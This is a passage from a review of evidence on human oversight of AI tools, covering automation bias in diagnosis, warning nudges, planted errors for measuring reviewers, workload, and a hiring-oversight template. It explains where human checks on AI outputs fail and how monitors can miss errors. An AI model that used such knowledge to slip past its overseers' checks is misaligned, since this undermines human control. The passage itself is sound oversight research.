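Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's errors. In their study, radiologists followed wrong advice less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the bare diagnosis. The step-by-step advice was also right more often. When the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though it remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. Some of the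 benefit may therefore have come from better answers rather than better checking. The AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

The evidence against lists is stronger. A list of five diagnoses can look complete, so a radiologist may stop looking for a sixth. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study, who chose among three candidate answers, also got worse at catching the AI's errors.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes replacing the recommendation with tools that help people test their own hypotheses. He objects that even cognitive forcing ends by explaining the machine's decision. With such a tool, a radiologist who suspected a stroke could ask what on the scan counts for and against it. This should weaken anchoring, but the radiologist would lose a recommendation that is often better than their own judgment.

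### Warnings about doubtful advice

Reviewers given explanations must still work out which advice is doubtful. A warning can help by directing their attention to a few cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who had planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations in an earlier trial, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

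Half the physicians also saw a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. It told them how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard benchmark. It also gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the nudge helped only on the three flawed cases, the gain on those was about 15 points.

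This is the most encouraging result for any of these designs, because the trial involved doctors, recent software and advice that was wrong half the time. But the physicians saw both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems the likelier cause, since participants in the heart-sound experiment also read an accuracy figure, which may have misled them.

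The light also depends on the other models detecting the mistake. Researchers had planted these errors, and a model that didn't make an error may easily detect it. But when a model makes an error on its own, other models often make it too. In Shi and colleagues' study, people corrected more of Claude Sonnet's errors than a second AI did on most sets of questions. If all four models are wrong, the doctor would see a green light beside bad advice, which could be worse than no light. A hospital should test the warning on its tool's real past errors before relying on it.

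### Planted errors

None of these designs measures how well an organisation's own reviewers are doing. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) suggests that executives who rely on human review should plant known errors to check this, and set thresholds at which the system must hand a case over. Neely is a consultant giving an opinion, and the post includes no trial of the idea.

Planting errors clearly works as a measurement. Anthropic's fake dangerous commands and the last block of heart sounds both exposed failures that nobody would have seen in ordinary records. Testing whether planted errors also make reviewers more careful would require a trial that randomly assigned only some reviewers to receive them.

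Planted errors can make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they normally are. If a tool is wrong on 2% of cases and the hospital adds errors to another 3%, reviewers see mistakes two and a half times as often as before and may stay more alert. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, so a hospital could reuse mistakes its tool made in the past. If it mixes in outputs known to be correct, it can also measure how often reviewers wrongly override the tool. The hospital also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

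### Time and workload

Almost every measure that makes people think takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first and followed the instructions took about 15% longer per case than those who saw the AI first (723 seconds against 631), and scored no better. If a hospital adds such a step without reducing the number of cases, its staff will have to rush other work.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI graded badly, or to focus on borderline cases where a point or two mattered.

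Those preferences come from four workshops, and the researchers didn't measure whether selective checking caught more errors. It seems likely to do so when reviewers know where the AI is weak, but it leaves the other answers unread. A teacher could also check a small random sample of those to see whether the AI had begun to fail somewhere unexpected.

### Authority, knowledge and protection from blame

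A well-designed screen is of little use to a reviewer who isn't allowed to act on what it shows. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to tell when they should, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the first two better than the others.

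A reviewer's authority depends on how much trouble an override causes. Gaube and colleagues list effort, cost and delay among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, staff will reject fewer recommendations, whatever their formal powers. An organisation can deliberately make the more dangerous choice slower, as Allegheny County did for dismissing its highest-risk reports.

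Reviewers need to know both the work and the tool. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, so junior staff are a poor choice of reviewer even though they are cheaper. General training in AI didn't fully protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial from the AI's errors. Training on the known failures of one particular tool might do more, because reviewers would know where to look, but that needs testing. Reviewers also need information that the AI never had, such as the patient's history or the caller's account. Without it, they can only repeat the AI's work.

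Protecting reviewers from blame is harder. If managers examine only the overrides that went badly, staff are safest accepting everything, as Albright's work on judges suggests. Managers could instead examine a random sample of all decisions, including those where the reviewer accepted the AI's output, and ask whether each was reasonable given what the reviewer knew. Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share accountability because these organizations can see patterns across thousands of cases that a doctor under time pressure can't.

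### The Dagstuhl framework and a hiring example

Gaube and colleagues turned conditions like these into a template that organisations can fill in. The template grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene and watch the effect. Different people run the same loop for single outputs, overall performance and compliance with the rules.

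One of their examples is a company that asks job applicants to record answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the recordings and scores each applicant's fit from 0% to 100%, and a hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, which can lower the score, and the errors are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English. The table applies the loop to that risk.

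| Step | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Warnings about one applicant's sound and transcript | Changes in scores between groups of applicants | Problems that the other two report |
| Assess risk | Is this score too low because of a bad transcript? | Is the software failing for a whole group? | Is the company treating these applicants unfairly? |
| Decide | Whether to use the score | Whether the software is still fit to use | Whether the problem breaks fairness rules |
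| Intervene | Ignore the score and judge the recording | Warn the others or stop the scoring | Stop the scoring and propose a fix |

A hiring manager can hear that one applicant had a bad microphone, but would need all the scores to see that applicants with a certain accent score ten points lower.

Filling in the template also showed that two people had formal responsibility for oversight, so each might have assumed that the other would act. Gaube and colleagues recommend clearer roles. A company would need to close other gaps in the example. All three overseers act at their own discretion, and the hiring manager, who must also fill the post quickly, has a reason to accept a doubtful score. A fixed rule would help, such as having the software withhold the score whenever the sound quality falls below a set level, so that the manager has no number to anchor on. The company would have to allow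 time for the manager to judge these applicants, which would take about 17 hours if 100 of 2,000 had poor sound and each recording took ten minutes.

The warning tool is also harder to build than it looks. It relies on the word error rate, the share of words that the software transcribes wrongly. Measuring that rate requires a correct transcript, which the company doesn't have for a new applicant, so the company would have to estimate the rate or pay someone to transcribe a sample. The company also wouldn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed, which is the same selective labels problem that courts have with detained defendants. Inviting a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants would give it some idea.

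Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and medical diagnosis, and found that it revealed hidden risks. They did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors or do less harm.

### Which choices have support

The trials don't favour the designs that people most often recommend.

| Design choice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Warnings based on other models | Supported by one trial with physicians and planted errors |
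| Explanations that are quicker to check than the task | Supported by five studies |
| Asking what an AI's plan takes for granted | Supported by one experiment on writing tasks |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Higher accuracy in one trial, possibly because the advice was better |
| Answering before seeing the AI | Mixed: more errors caught on meals, no benefit on heart sounds, no clear difference in diagnosis |
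| Displayed confidence | No clear benefit of its own |
| Explanations in general | Failed to improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence |
| Lists of possible answers | Failed: radiologists followed more wrong advice |
| Planted errors as a way to keep reviewers alert | No trial support yet |
| Lighter workloads, tool-specific training and protection from blame | Plausible, but without trials that isolate their effect |

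An organisation with money for only one of these should probably start with planted errors, despite the lack of trials. Most of the other results come from a single experiment with another organisation's staff and software. A hospital that knows its catch rate and false override rate can try a warning light for three months and see whether either changes.
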